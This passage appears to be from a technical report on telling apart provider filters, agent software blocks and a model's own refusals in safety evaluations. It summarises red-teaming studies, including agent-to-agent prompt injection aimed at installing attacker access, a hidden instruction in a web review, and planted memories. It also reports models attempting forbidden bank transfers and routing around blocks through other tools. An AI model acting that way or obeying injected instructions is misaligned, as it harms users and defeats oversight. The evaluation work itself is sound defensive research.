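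Shadow evaluation provides much of the missing information by running every layer on every input and recording each verdict, without letting any verdict end the run. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses a simple version. The evaluators collect the model's response to each test prompt, run every guardrail on that response, and log the verdicts and running times. Because all the guardrails run on the same text, anyone with the logs can count how often two of them catch the same attack.

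Running every layer on every request takes more computing time. CASCADE's LLM reviewer took 2.5 seconds per request and ran on 1,628 of the 5,000 texts, a little over an hour in total. At that speed, running it on all 5,000 would take about three and a half hours. A builder can reduce the load by shadowing only a random sample of traffic, or by replaying stored prompts when the machines are idle. Users can stay protected because the live system can enforce its first block while a copy of the request continues through the other layers. The system must never execute a tool call from the copy, only check whether the permission would have allowed it.

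Companies also use shadow runs to try out a new layer before it can block anyone. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber does this with a guardrail that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. Uber runs the guardrail on live traffic without enforcing its decisions, and adds legitimate requests that are missing from its allowlist. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a new check that misfired on its first day in shadow mode because about ten sources shared a star-rating field that was legitimately repetitive. The developers fixed it the same day, and the check then ran for 26 days without firing. That is decent evidence that the check rarely raises false alarms, but not that it catches real problems, since there may have been none to catch. Live requests aren't labeled with correct answers, so when a shadow layer disagrees with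 the active one, a person still has to work out which was right.

Extra computing can't show how an output check would have handled a response the model never wrote. In the phishing example, the model refused and the output checks passed the refusal, so that run doesn't show whether they would have blocked a phishing message. A partial remedy is to test output checks on stored harmful responses, collected from earlier successful attacks or from a model with little safety training. The evaluator gives the check each response, along with the prompt if the check needs both, and records how many the check blocks. Pal and colleagues' benchmark includes agent responses as well as user requests, so evaluators can use it for this test.

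The result is an estimate of how often the check would catch a harmful response if one arrived. It doesn't fill in the missing entry for request 4182, because this model might have written something easier or harder to recognise. Session-based layers have a similar problem. A student who gets blocked may rephrase and try again, so a test that blocks nothing won't produce the sessions that Layer 4 is meant to catch.

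### Deciding whether a response is a refusal

Filters and gates usually return an error code or a fixed message, which a program can find by exact match. Zhang and colleagues separated guard blocks from model refusals this way. Exact matching produces few false positives, but it fails if someone rewords or translates the message. It also works poorly for a model's own refusals, because their wording varies so much. For those, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three methods: searching for typical phrases, running a trained classifier, or using a general-purpose LLM as a judge.

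Phrase lists mostly err by missing refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mainly because the models had declined indirectly. The original phrase search in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) missed "I can't" when the model wrote it with a curly apostrophe. An evaluator who misses refusals undercounts the attacks the model stopped and, if they count every unflagged response as a successful attack, also underestimates the system's safety.

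A phrase list's error rate depends on the responses it classifies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, which can classify responses as well as prompts, agreed on 96.3%. Those figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed, so they probably overstate the accuracy of both methods.

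LLM judges can also err the other way, by labelling answers as refusals. Three annotators in *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reviewed 500 responses that a small LLM judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. An evaluator who relied on that judge would credit the model with stopping requests it had answered.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight LLM judges label the same 900 responses from one model as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. The share they called refusals ranged from 62% to 80%, so the choice of judge would decide whether a layer count credited about 160 responses to the model. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, never used the compliance label, while another used it 179 times. Llama tended to call harmful answers evasive, especially when the attack had framed the request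 as fiction or history. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the responses, because most were plain refusals that any judge would recognise. A simple count of how often the judge used each label would have exposed the problem.

Raw agreement is therefore a poor test of a judge. Cohen's kappa corrects it for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

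For Llama-3.1-8B, kappa was only 0.45, which implies that about 60% agreement would have occurred by chance. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, by contrast, a judge trained to recognise refusals reached 0.80 against human labels. The people reached 0.81 with one another, so the judge was about as good as another person would be, at least on those responses.

To check a judge, an evaluator needs people to label a sample without knowing what the judge decided. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 100 responses, mostly of types where errors were likely, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual phrases. The annotator saw neither the judges' verdicts nor the model's name. Where the study's two judges agreed, they matched the annotator on 81 of 89 responses. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges had called a compliant answer a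 refusal. However, only one person labelled the sample. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two people labelled 100 responses independently and then settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled labels 95% of the time, although with a sample of 100 the true figure could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

Many of the remaining disagreements come from responses that are neither refusals nor compliance. The judge in *SpeechJBB* (2026) could also label a response as a deflection, meaning it went off topic. Its labels differed from human labels in 54 of 360 comparisons, and 52 of those mismatches involved deflections. The human annotators agreed with each other only 84% to 89% of the time, so a better judge would not remove all the uncertainty. It is safer to record partial answers and deflections under their own labels, and to report the model's share of the stops both with and without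 them.

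## How can a provider's filter be told apart from the model's own refusal?

A builder can log every decision its own gates make, but it can observe the provider's filter and the model only through responses from the provider's API, the interface through which the application calls the model. If a response carries the category "cyber", a classifier blocked the request. If it contains an ordinary sentence declining to help, the model probably wrote it. Other responses, such as empty ones, have several possible causes. Zhang and colleagues got some empty responses from a vendor's filter, but a timeout or a bug in the builder's code can also produce them.

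### What the caller receives

Every reply from a web service has a status code, such as 200 for success or 400 for a rejected request. A model API usually adds a stop reason, a short label for why the output ended. The table shows how three providers use these signals, according to OpenAI's *Get a model response* and *Cybersecurity checks*, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and Microsoft's *Default safety policies*.

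| API | Filter blocks the prompt | Filter cuts off the response | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Error with a code such as "bio_policy" or "cyber_policy" | Response marked incomplete, with the reason "content_filter", or an error partway through the stream | A separate "refusal" part in the message, or ordinary text |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no content, often a category | The same stop reason after partial output | Stop reason "refusal", or ordinary text |
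| Microsoft Azure | Status 400, with an error naming the risk category | An error naming the risk category | Ordinary text |

Anthropic's blocks arrive with HTTP status 200, so software that treats every 200 as an answer will count them as answers. AWS documents the same stop reason, category and explanation for Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, its cloud service for models.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that classifier blocks and model refusals both carry the stop reason "refusal", so the stop reason alone doesn't identify the layer. It also explains that the category shows which classifier acted, so a refusal with a category came from a classifier. Anthropic's four categories cover cyber misuse, biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic leaves the category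 empty when a refusal fits none of the four, and describes the empty value as normal and permanent, so a refusal without a category could have come from either layer.

The word "refusal" also refers to different layers in different software. OpenAI uses it for the model's own decision to refuse. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses it for a classifier that interrupts the output, and has separate stop reasons for filtered content and for guardrail interventions. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), relabels Claude's classifier refusals as "content_filter". Someone who combines results from these tools by matching labels would credit some filter blocks to the model. Storing the provider's raw response and translating it later is safer.

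Software can miss a stop reason because of its spelling. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six models on a question-and-answer game. Its check for replies that had hit the length limit looked for Anthropic's stop reason, "max_tokens", but Google's Gemini returns "MAX_TOKENS", so the check missed Gemini's cut-off replies. The software then treated fragments of unfinished reasoning as moves in 33 of Gemini's 68 games. Gemini appeared to lose all eight games at the largest size, but won six of the eight when Potash reran them at a lower reasoning setting. A program could likewise fail silently if it didn't recognise a filter's stop reason. Potash's revised check ignores capitalisation and warns about any stop reason it doesn't recognise.

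OpenAI's documentation of its error codes can mislead developers. The API reference lists 21 codes but omits "cyber_policy", which the cybersecurity page tells developers to expect. Another code on the list, "invalid_prompt", could cover a badly formatted prompt as well as an unsafe one. A third, "misalignment_policy_violation", comes with labels such as potentially unintended data transfer or destructive activity. It seems to concern what the model was doing, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the user attempted an attack.

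An OpenAI error may not be caused by the request that returned it. According to OpenAI, an organisation whose traffic crosses a threshold of suspicious cyber activity can temporarily lose access to a model, and its requests then return "cyber_policy". If the organisation has an agreement that OpenAI won't retain its data, the same code can also mean that a classifier flagged a single request. A builder that doesn't send a separate identifier for each user can lose access for everyone because of what one user did. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes another error for a blocked user, which appears on all of that user's later requests, including harmless ones. An evaluator who sent 100 attacks from one account could trigger a block on the tenth and then wrongly count the remaining 90 as attacks that the filter detected.

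Model refusals are easy to miss on OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, about a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format, says that software can detect safety refusals. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users describe refusals that arrived as ordinary text with the refusal field empty. The thread is weak evidence about current models, but an evaluator can easily check for such refusals by running a refusal judge on the text as well as reading the field.

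### When a different model answers

When a provider passes a flagged request to another model, an evaluator may credit the wrong model with the answer or the refusal. Anthropic's API passes requests on only if the builder has listed fallback models, up to a maximum of three. When a classifier declines a request, the API sends it to the next model on the list. The response names the model that answered, and a usage record lists every attempt.

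Refusals on later turns are harder to attribute. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses don't mark a switch, because no model declined anything on that turn. An evaluator who sends several test prompts in one conversation could therefore attribute Opus 4.8's refusals to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues recommend the usage record as the reliable way to tell which model answered. For an attribution test, it is simpler to leave fallback off and start a new conversation for each prompt.

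Fallback can also make the number of refusals depend on traffic. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the caller gets the first model's refusal instead of the second model's answer. An increase in refusals caused by heavy traffic could then be mistaken for a stricter filter. Anthropic notes that Opus has its own safety systems, so one request can go through two sets of classifiers and two models before the user gets a refusal.

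Anthropic's own apps switch models by default when a request is flagged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. When independent testers evaluated Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded each switch in a separate log event. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, testers had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. Testers who used the API without fallback got refusals for the same kinds of prompt. The same benchmark could therefore produce a mixture of two models' answers in Claude Code and missing answers through the API.

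OpenAI has also rerouted requests. Its *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers sent suspicious traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, an older coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Developers could see which model had responded in their API request logs, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. The checks applied largely to whole accounts, so earlier activity could affect a harmless request. In a more recent forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, users complain of unannounced switches in ChatGPT. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff says that account activity can limit access to some models. The thread doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat ChatGPT results as results for a particular model.

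### Three studies with missing answers

Three studies from 2026 encountered filters while measuring something else. They differ in how well they ruled out other explanations for the blocks.

In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models sets of invented documents, such as receipts and logbook notes, with a logic puzzle hidden in them. The material is harmless, but Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 14 of 600 puzzles. A content filter blocked 585, according to Eisner, and one request failed in transit. On the 14 it answered, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the hidden facts, where 1 is perfect. With the missing answers counted as zeros, its overall score was 0.023, the lowest of any model.

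The fourteen puzzles that got past the filter show that the score of 0.023 mostly measures whether the model answered at all. Eisner marks such scores as lower bounds. The fourteen are not a random sample, so they can't be used to infer how well the model would have done on the rest, although several were among the hardest.

It is less certain that a filter was responsible for all 585. Eisner defines "filtered" as a content block on the provider's side, but doesn't specify which API signal counted as one. If it was the stop reason "refusal", the total could include refusals by the model. Eisner does rule out a fault in the test software, since Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles that stated the logic formally but only some of those written as prose. Either a filter or a trained refusal could produce this pattern. A filter is the likelier explanation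 for Fable 5.1, because it would be odd for a model to refuse nearly every puzzle about shipping records. However, the category on each block would have been much better evidence.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Young and Moody had five models label 6,675 malicious prompts as requests for working code or requests for information, without carrying them out. One of the five, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, initially returned 131 errors. Eight cleared on a retry, but the other 123 came back every time with status 403, which means the server refused access.

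Young and Moody had reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model hosts. The host was OpenInference, which shares its name with the tracing specification. Harmless test calls, such as "Say OK", succeeded with the same account and model during the same period, so neither an outage nor an account limit explains the errors. The errors were concentrated in the most openly harmful material, with 115 errors on the 520 prompts from one benchmark. Young and Moody infer that the host filtered the prompts before the model received them.

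That inference convincingly rules out the model, because a model's refusal would have arrived as text. The filter's location is less certain, since a caller can't easily tell whether the forwarding service or the host behind it blocked the request. "Say OK" is also much shorter than a typical test prompt, so a harmless request of similar length and format would have been a better control. The missing labels had little effect on the main study. At least three of the other models agreed in 119 of the 123 cases, and the remaining four prompts got no label because the models split two-two.

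Potash's study includes an example of an inconsistent filter. The study uses a game in which one copy of a model sees up to 1,024 introductory paragraphs from Wikipedia and asks yes-or-no questions to identify the one given to another copy. Two Chinese providers, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected the largest sets with a status 400 error. The error messages described the content as high risk or potentially sensitive, which pointed to a filter, but they applied to the whole prompt of about 126,000 tokens (word fragments) and didn't identify the offending paragraph.

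Potash found the paragraphs by repeatedly halving the set and resubmitting it. The first search on Moonshot took 105 calls. The paragraphs that triggered Moonshot's filter were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. On Z.ai, removing the paragraph about the activist made the set pass, so Potash never tested whether the other two also triggered Z.ai's filter.

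Moonshot's filter was inconsistent. It blocked ten identical requests in a row, but two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed, and one of the eight largest games ran to the end. A single false pass would have sent the search into the wrong half of the documents. Potash therefore accepted a block immediately, but a pass only after three in a row.

### What changes when the tester controls the filters

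Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had an easier task because it could switch filters on and off. Its study *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three unnamed cloud platforms, each running the same model. Unit 42 set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, in one run with only the input filter on and in another with only the output filter on.

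| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter alone | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | Jailbreaks refused by model, input filter off | Blocked by output filter | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 109 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 109 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 109 | 8 | 6 |

With the input filter off, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks on every platform, leaving 14 for the output filter to catch. The input filters' block counts overstate how much protection the filters added, as WildGuard's did. On Platform 3, the input filter's 114 blocks prevented at most 14 successful attacks, assuming the model responded the same way each time. The filter also blocked 131 harmless prompts.

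Unit 42 finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the results can't be used to rank today's services. The counts are also inconsistent. Unit 42's report gives the output filters' blocks as 9, 13 and 8, but elsewhere as 2, 1 and 0. For Platform 1, it reports 65 jailbreaks blocked at the input and 51 missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for. The design is still good, because disabling the input filter exposed refusals by the model that the filter would otherwise have hidden.

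### A procedure for unclear responses

Suppose the email assistant sends the phishing request to its provider and gets back an error with no category. The builder should first save the raw response, including the request identifier, the serving model and any partial output. A named safety category is good evidence that a filter caused the block, and a written refusal that ends normally is good evidence that the model itself refused. If the response contains neither, the builder needs to run some tests.

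The first test is a harmless control call using the same account, model and route, made at about the same time. If the control fails too, the cause is probably an outage, a rate limit or a restriction on the account, and the error is weak evidence that the phishing request was blocked for its content. The control should resemble the failed request, so here it could be an email of the same length that invites the clerk to a meeting. If the invitation goes through and the phishing request does not, the content is the likely cause. The control also needs a new conversation because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, refused content stays in the history and can trigger the block again.

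The builder should then repeat the original request, also in new conversations. Errors that clear on a retry, like Young and Moody's eight, are usually transient faults, but an inconsistent filter can produce the same pattern. Potash's rule of three passes protects against mistaking a lucky pass for permission. If a filter blocks a prompt 80% of the time and each call is independent, a single call passes 20% of the time, but three in a row pass only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The protection is weaker if verdicts come in runs, as Moonshot's ten consecutive blocks may suggest, so it is better to spread the repeats over several hours. Trusting a single block made sense for Potash, who wanted to find the paragraphs that could cause one. Someone measuring how well the filter protects the application should report the share of repeats that it blocked.

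Control calls and repeats can show that the content caused the block, but not always which layer was responsible. If the model has open weights, the builder can run the same version on its own machines with no filter and send it the same prompt. Any refusal must then come from the model. If the local copy writes the phishing email every time, the hosted service almost certainly has another layer that stopped it. If the local copy refuses, the model might have stopped the attack even without the filter. Young and Moody's 123 prompts would suit this test well.

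The comparison is less reliable if the two copies of the model differ. A host may compress the model to save memory, add its own system prompt or use different sampling settings, and any of these can change how often the model refuses. The builder should therefore first check that the two copies respond similarly to prompts that no filter blocks.

Nobody outside the company can run a local copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Where the provider allows it, as Microsoft does on Azure, the customer can change the filter's settings while keeping the model the same, as Unit 42 did. The account's access level must also stay the same. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme for approved security professionals, some models refuse less often, but only if the customer turns the programme on for the request. OpenAI's responses include a field showing which access programme applied. If results differ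 between two programmes, the tester can't tell from that which layer changed, because the provider could have relaxed the filter, the model or both.

Some responses will still fit more than one explanation, and the builder should record these as "unknown". Assigning them all to the filter or all to the model gives the limits of the filter's share:

F / (F + M + U) ≤ filter's share ≤ (F + U) / (F + M + U),

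where F is the number of confirmed filter blocks, M the number of confirmed model refusals and U the number of unknown stops. With 40 filter blocks, 40 model refusals and 20 unknowns, the filter's share is somewhere between 40% and 60%. For Fable 5.1 in EnigmaForge, if none of the 585 blocks came with a category, the range would be 0% to 100%. Timeouts and network failures should stay out of the calculation unless there is reason to think that a safety layer caused them.

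### How much should a provider disclose?

Most of this testing would be unnecessary if providers labelled every block with the layer that made it. Developers need that information to fix false alarms, because if a provider's filter blocks a harmless request, changing the application's system prompt may achieve nothing, and the developer may have to ask the provider for help. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who report repeated mistaken blocks to supply the exact message, the model, the product, the time and the request identifier. A developer who logged only "refused" would lack most of these details. Auditors also need to know which layer blocked a request, or they may mistake a filter's strictness for a model's lack of ability. A reader of EnigmaForge's overall scores could easily make this mistake.

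Attribution is hardest when the provider gives no sign that a safeguard has acted. While Anthropic hid the weakening of Fable 5's answers, a builder could only have concluded that the model was bad at the task. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had made the wrong trade-off and switched to a visible fallback within two days of the model's release.

However, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that attackers do better against a layered defence when they can tell which layer blocked them. They therefore recommend that providers not reveal the layer.

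A builder can reduce this conflict within its own application by logging the category privately and showing every user the same message. But an attacker can still open an account with the provider and read the API responses directly. Providers have other ways to make probing harder without hiding the reason for a block from everyone else. For Opus 5, Anthropic charges for certain refused requests, even when the block comes before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. OpenAI can suspend access after repeated suspicious requests.

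A reasonable compromise would be to return a broad reason immediately and keep the full record of layers under the request identifier. Verified developers and auditors could look up the record later, for a limited number of requests. Auditors can usually wait a day for it. An attacker posing as a developer might still get some records, but the delay and the limit would make them much less useful for refining an attack.

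## How can a block by the agent's software be told apart from a refusal by its model?

A chatbot that agrees to a harmful request usually gives an answer that is harmful in itself, whereas an agent's model that agrees only proposes an action, which the agent's software then runs or blocks. If the software blocks it, the outcome is the same as if the model had refused. A builder who looks only at outcomes may conclude that the model is safe, then loosen the software's restrictions or move the model to an agent without them.

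Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested Llama 3.1 on simulated bank transfers. The rules barred any transfer above $1,000 and any attempt to split a larger one. When the model had no tools and could only write text, it never broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, the model refused in text to move $2,000. It then attempted the full transfer when the software was set to block violations, and made two transfers of $1,000 when it wasn't. The account balances in the blocked run would not show that the model had attempted the transfer.

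For requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs with blocking on, and completed one in 41% of runs with blocking off. The software therefore blocked a transfer in about twice as many runs as would have ended in a violation without it. Yu and colleagues don't fully explain why so many attempts failed with blocking off. Both models in the study are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the method works for any agent.

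To identify the stopping layer, a builder needs to know what the model proposed, what the software decided and what actually happened. For the email assistant, the possibilities include these:

| What the model did | What the software did | Was the email sent? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, with no tool call | Nothing to decide | No | Model |
| Called the send function | Denied the call | No | Tool permission |
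| Called the send function | Allowed the call, but the mail server was down | No | A fault, not a safety layer |
| Called the send function | Allowed the call | Yes | Nothing |

Some evaluations merge the first two rows. *ClawGuard* (2026), which tests a defence that checks an agent's tool calls, uses an LLM judge to label some failed attacks as an "explicit refusal". The label covers both refusals by the agent and visible blocks by the defence, so the resulting refusal rate doesn't show how many attacks each one stopped.

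It helps to record how far each attack got. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) ran 328 test cases on seven agents and recorded the furthest stage that the evidence showed each run had reached. One stage is an unsafe attempt with no evidence that it succeeded, and the next is a confirmed violation. Some combinations of agent and model had nearly identical attack success rates but stopped attacks at different stages. But the stage doesn't identify which layer stopped the attack, because an attempt can fail through a block or an ordinary error.

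### Recording what passes between the agent and the model

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, by Yuelin Han, sorts attacks by the layer that decided the outcome. Han placed a gateway, a program that relays traffic, between each agent and its model. The gateway copied every request and reply in full, including any labels the agent's software had added. Neither the attacker nor the agent could alter the copy. The replies show what the model agreed to do, and the state of the test machine helps show whether the action took effect.

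The main experiment had 900 runs, with each of three attacks run 20 times on each of 15 combinations of agent and model. The agents were hermes, openclaw and Claude Code, and the five models all came from Chinese companies. In each attack, another agent sent what looked like routine work and tried to get the target to install a program that would give the attacker access to decoy files. Han sorted the runs into four classes.

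| Class | What happened | Layer that decided it | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part | Model | 451 | 50.11% |
| B | The model began the harmful part, then stopped by itself | Model | 124 | 13.78% |
| C | The model did everything the attacker asked, but the software blocked it | Agent's software | 82 | 9.11% |
| D | The attack reached its goal | None | 243 | 27.00% |

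An attack success rate would report only the last row. The other rows show that the model stopped 575 of the 657 failed attacks (88%) and the software stopped 82. The software had fewer chances because it could block only actions the model attempted. It blocked 25% of the 325 attacks that the model didn't stop by itself (classes C and D).

Han tuned the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible, so the shares don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Comparing the three agents is more informative, because they all ran the same models against the same attacks. Han reports the shares in classes A and D for each agent, and the middle column below is the remainder.

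| Agent | Model refused (A) | Model stopped partway or software blocked (B and C) | Attack completed (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| openclaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Models refused more often in Claude Code than in openclaw, yet almost twice as many attacks succeeded in Claude Code, so choosing between the two by refusal rate would favor the agent that let more attacks through.

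The clearest case is one attack on the model kimi-k2.7-code. In openclaw, the attack got past the model's initial judgement in all 20 runs but never reached its goal. With the same model, the attack succeeded in 35% of runs in hermes and in every run in Claude Code. Han credits openclaw's software with the blocks. The two openclaw figures alone don't prove this. Han counts class B as a breach of the model, so the figures would also fit runs in which the model complied at first and then refused. Either way, the attack's zero success rate in openclaw would be a poor reason to trust the model in another agent.

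None of the four classes covers a block by a provider's filter. Han accessed all five models through their companies' interfaces, so a filter could have blocked some requests before the model received them. Two of the models come from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose filters rejected harmless Wikipedia paragraphs in Potash's tests. Han doesn't report any filter blocks, but an evaluator could easily put one in class A and credit the model for it.

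### How reliable are the four classes?

The records were too long for people to read in full, so Han used an AI agent to sort the runs. The agent judged each run twice and gave the same answer both times on 806 of the 900, or 89.6%. People settled the other 94, which were 91 disagreements and 3 runs that the agent couldn't classify. Cohen's kappa between the two rounds was 0.85.

The judge's labels were consistent across two rounds, but it could have made the same mistakes in both. Han checked for this by labelling 90 of the runs by hand. The judge matched the human labels on 85 in one round and 84 in the other, and recognised every completed attack. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy on the full set, since its two rounds agreed on at least 87 of the 90 runs, a higher rate than on the full set.

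The count of completed attacks is therefore fairly reliable, but the split between B and C is less so. Han acknowledges that the boundary between them is not strictly defined. If the model starts installing the program, the software blocks the first step, and the model gives up, Han's rules put the case in class C because the refusal followed a block. But the model also stopped partway, as in class B, so a judge could easily confuse the two. The combined share of B and C, 22.9%, is more reliable than the separate figures. An evaluator could avoid the problem by recording the software's first block and the model's next move as separate events.

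What the model does after a block matters because the block doesn't always end the attack. Han found that the model often tried to get the same result another way, such as writing a file through a different tool. If that worked, the run ended in class D even though the software had blocked an action. Someone counting blocked calls would then credit the software with stopping an attack that succeeded.

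### Blocked calls and harmless tasks

Blocked calls are also hard to interpret when there is no attack. *TACT-Bench* (2026) ran two guards on 1,242 harmless sessions each and compared every blocked call with a list of what the task authorised. One of the guards, Tool-Guard, blocked 32 calls, none of which was authorised. It was right to block them because the model had overstepped its task, even though blocks in harmless sessions look like false alarms.

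The second, Policy-Guard, blocked 374 calls, of which 322 were authorised. It delayed 175 of the authorised calls until a required step, such as user confirmation, was complete. It never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 sessions, and the agent failed its task in 100 of those sessions. A log needs at least three values to distinguish these cases: unauthorised and blocked, authorised but delayed, and authorised but never approved.

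A guard on tool calls also can't stop harm that needs no tool. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests such a guard and reports that the success rate of attacks needing no tool call fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard let through no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the text of the response. An evaluator who checked only the tool log would find no violation in these attacks.

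A model that makes no tool call hasn't necessarily refused. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested models on harmful requests with a search tool available. Mistral-7B made no search call in 273 responses, but in 64.5% of those it answered the request from what it already knew. A response counts as a refusal only if it contains neither a harmful call nor a harmful answer.

### Refusals that the application causes

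Even when the records clearly show that the model refused, the agent's software may be the reason. Models refused more often in hermes partly because hermes adds a warning that the message comes from an untrusted outside agent and that the model shouldn't follow instructions in it. Openclaw adds a label showing only how the message arrived, and Claude Code adds no label.

Han tested the warning on the pairing of model and attack where the agents differed most, which used deepseek-v4-pro. With the warning, the model refused in all 20 runs in hermes, while the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in the other two agents. Han then replaced the warning with a label that described the message as routine, keeping the model, the attack and the agent's permissions the same. The share of completed attacks rose from 0% to 60% (12 of 20 runs).

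With 20 runs, the true rate under the new label could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, but chance can't explain a rise of that size from zero. A bigger problem is that the new label wasn't neutral. Calling a message routine may reassure the model, so some of the increase could come from that and not from the missing warning. The effect is probably smaller for other models and attacks, since Han picked the combination with the largest gap.

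Two other tests avoid the wording problem because they added a warning where there was none. In the first, the attacker's tool was already installed in hermes, and the attack succeeded in 95% of runs. After Han added a warning to the tool's description, the model refused every time. In the second, Han planted a memory of an earlier successful attack, which raised the success rate from 0% to 35%. Marking the memory as unverified brought it back to 0%. All of these runs were attacks, so they don't measure how many legitimate requests the warnings would make the model refuse.

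Han's scheme treats the labels inconsistently. It lists them among the defences of the agent's software, but puts the refusals they cause in class A, which it attributes to the model. Without hermes's warning, some of the 451 class A refusals would probably have been completed attacks. The model is still the stopping layer in those runs, but the record should also include the exact labels and instructions it received. Otherwise, a builder might replace hermes with another agent and expect the refusals to continue.

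Other studies have produced refusals without changing the model's training. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a set of harmful tasks when they ran as plain agents. After the researchers added a safety reasoning step and a tool the model could call to refuse, both models refused over 90% of the tasks. Because the two were added together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The effect was smaller in *Before Retrieval Begins*, where a safety warning, a restricted description of the tool, or both reduced harmful tool calls by 14.2 percentage points on average. With both in place, models still made the call on 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

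*LITMUS* (2026) added instructions that told the agent to state the concrete effect of an action before taking it, and to refuse if the effect was harmful. Refusals increased substantially, but attacks that involved running code still succeeded 32% of the time on one model and 14% on the other. A builder who uses such instructions still needs to check what happened on the machine.

The software around a model can also remove refusals. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models into five scientific research agents and sent them 50 harmful chemistry requests. In at least one of three tries, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests by itself and to 72% inside an agent called DrugAgent. An attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the agents.

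The effect depended on the agent. With STELLA, another of the five, results for direct requests were unchanged or slightly better, and some combinations of agent and model were safer than the model alone. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of the software caused this, since the agents differ in their instructions, tools and number of model calls. Results also differ between general-purpose agents. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports an attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 40.0% in one agent and 48.6% in another, and *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports more than a fourfold difference for a single model. A refusal rate measured on a model by itself is therefore weak evidence about an agent built on it.

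### When the refusal comes from a rule in the prompt

The system prompt can have the same effect as a label. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* tests a concert-ticket assistant that can fetch web pages. In one version, the system prompt contains a list of addresses the model may fetch and an instruction to refuse all others. The evaluators tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each.

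Without the rules, Llama 3.3 carried out all 40 direct attacks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused them all. With the rules, all three models refused every direct attack. A log of those runs would show the same 40 refusals for each model, even though the rules were necessary only for Llama's. A builder who removed the rules to shorten the prompt would lose all protection against these attacks with Llama, but none with the other two models.

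The indirect attack was an instruction hidden in a concert review. Adding the rules cut its successes on gpt-oss-120b from 5 in 10 to none, but on Llama they rose from 6 in 10 to 10 in 10. The other five models resisted the attack with and without the rules. The study concludes that the rules amplified the attack on Llama, which is doubtful because the attack changed too. For the version with rules, the evaluators added text to the review claiming that the list of allowed addresses had been extended. This text may have caused the increase, and with only ten trials, all in one conversation, a rise from 6 to 10 could also be chance.

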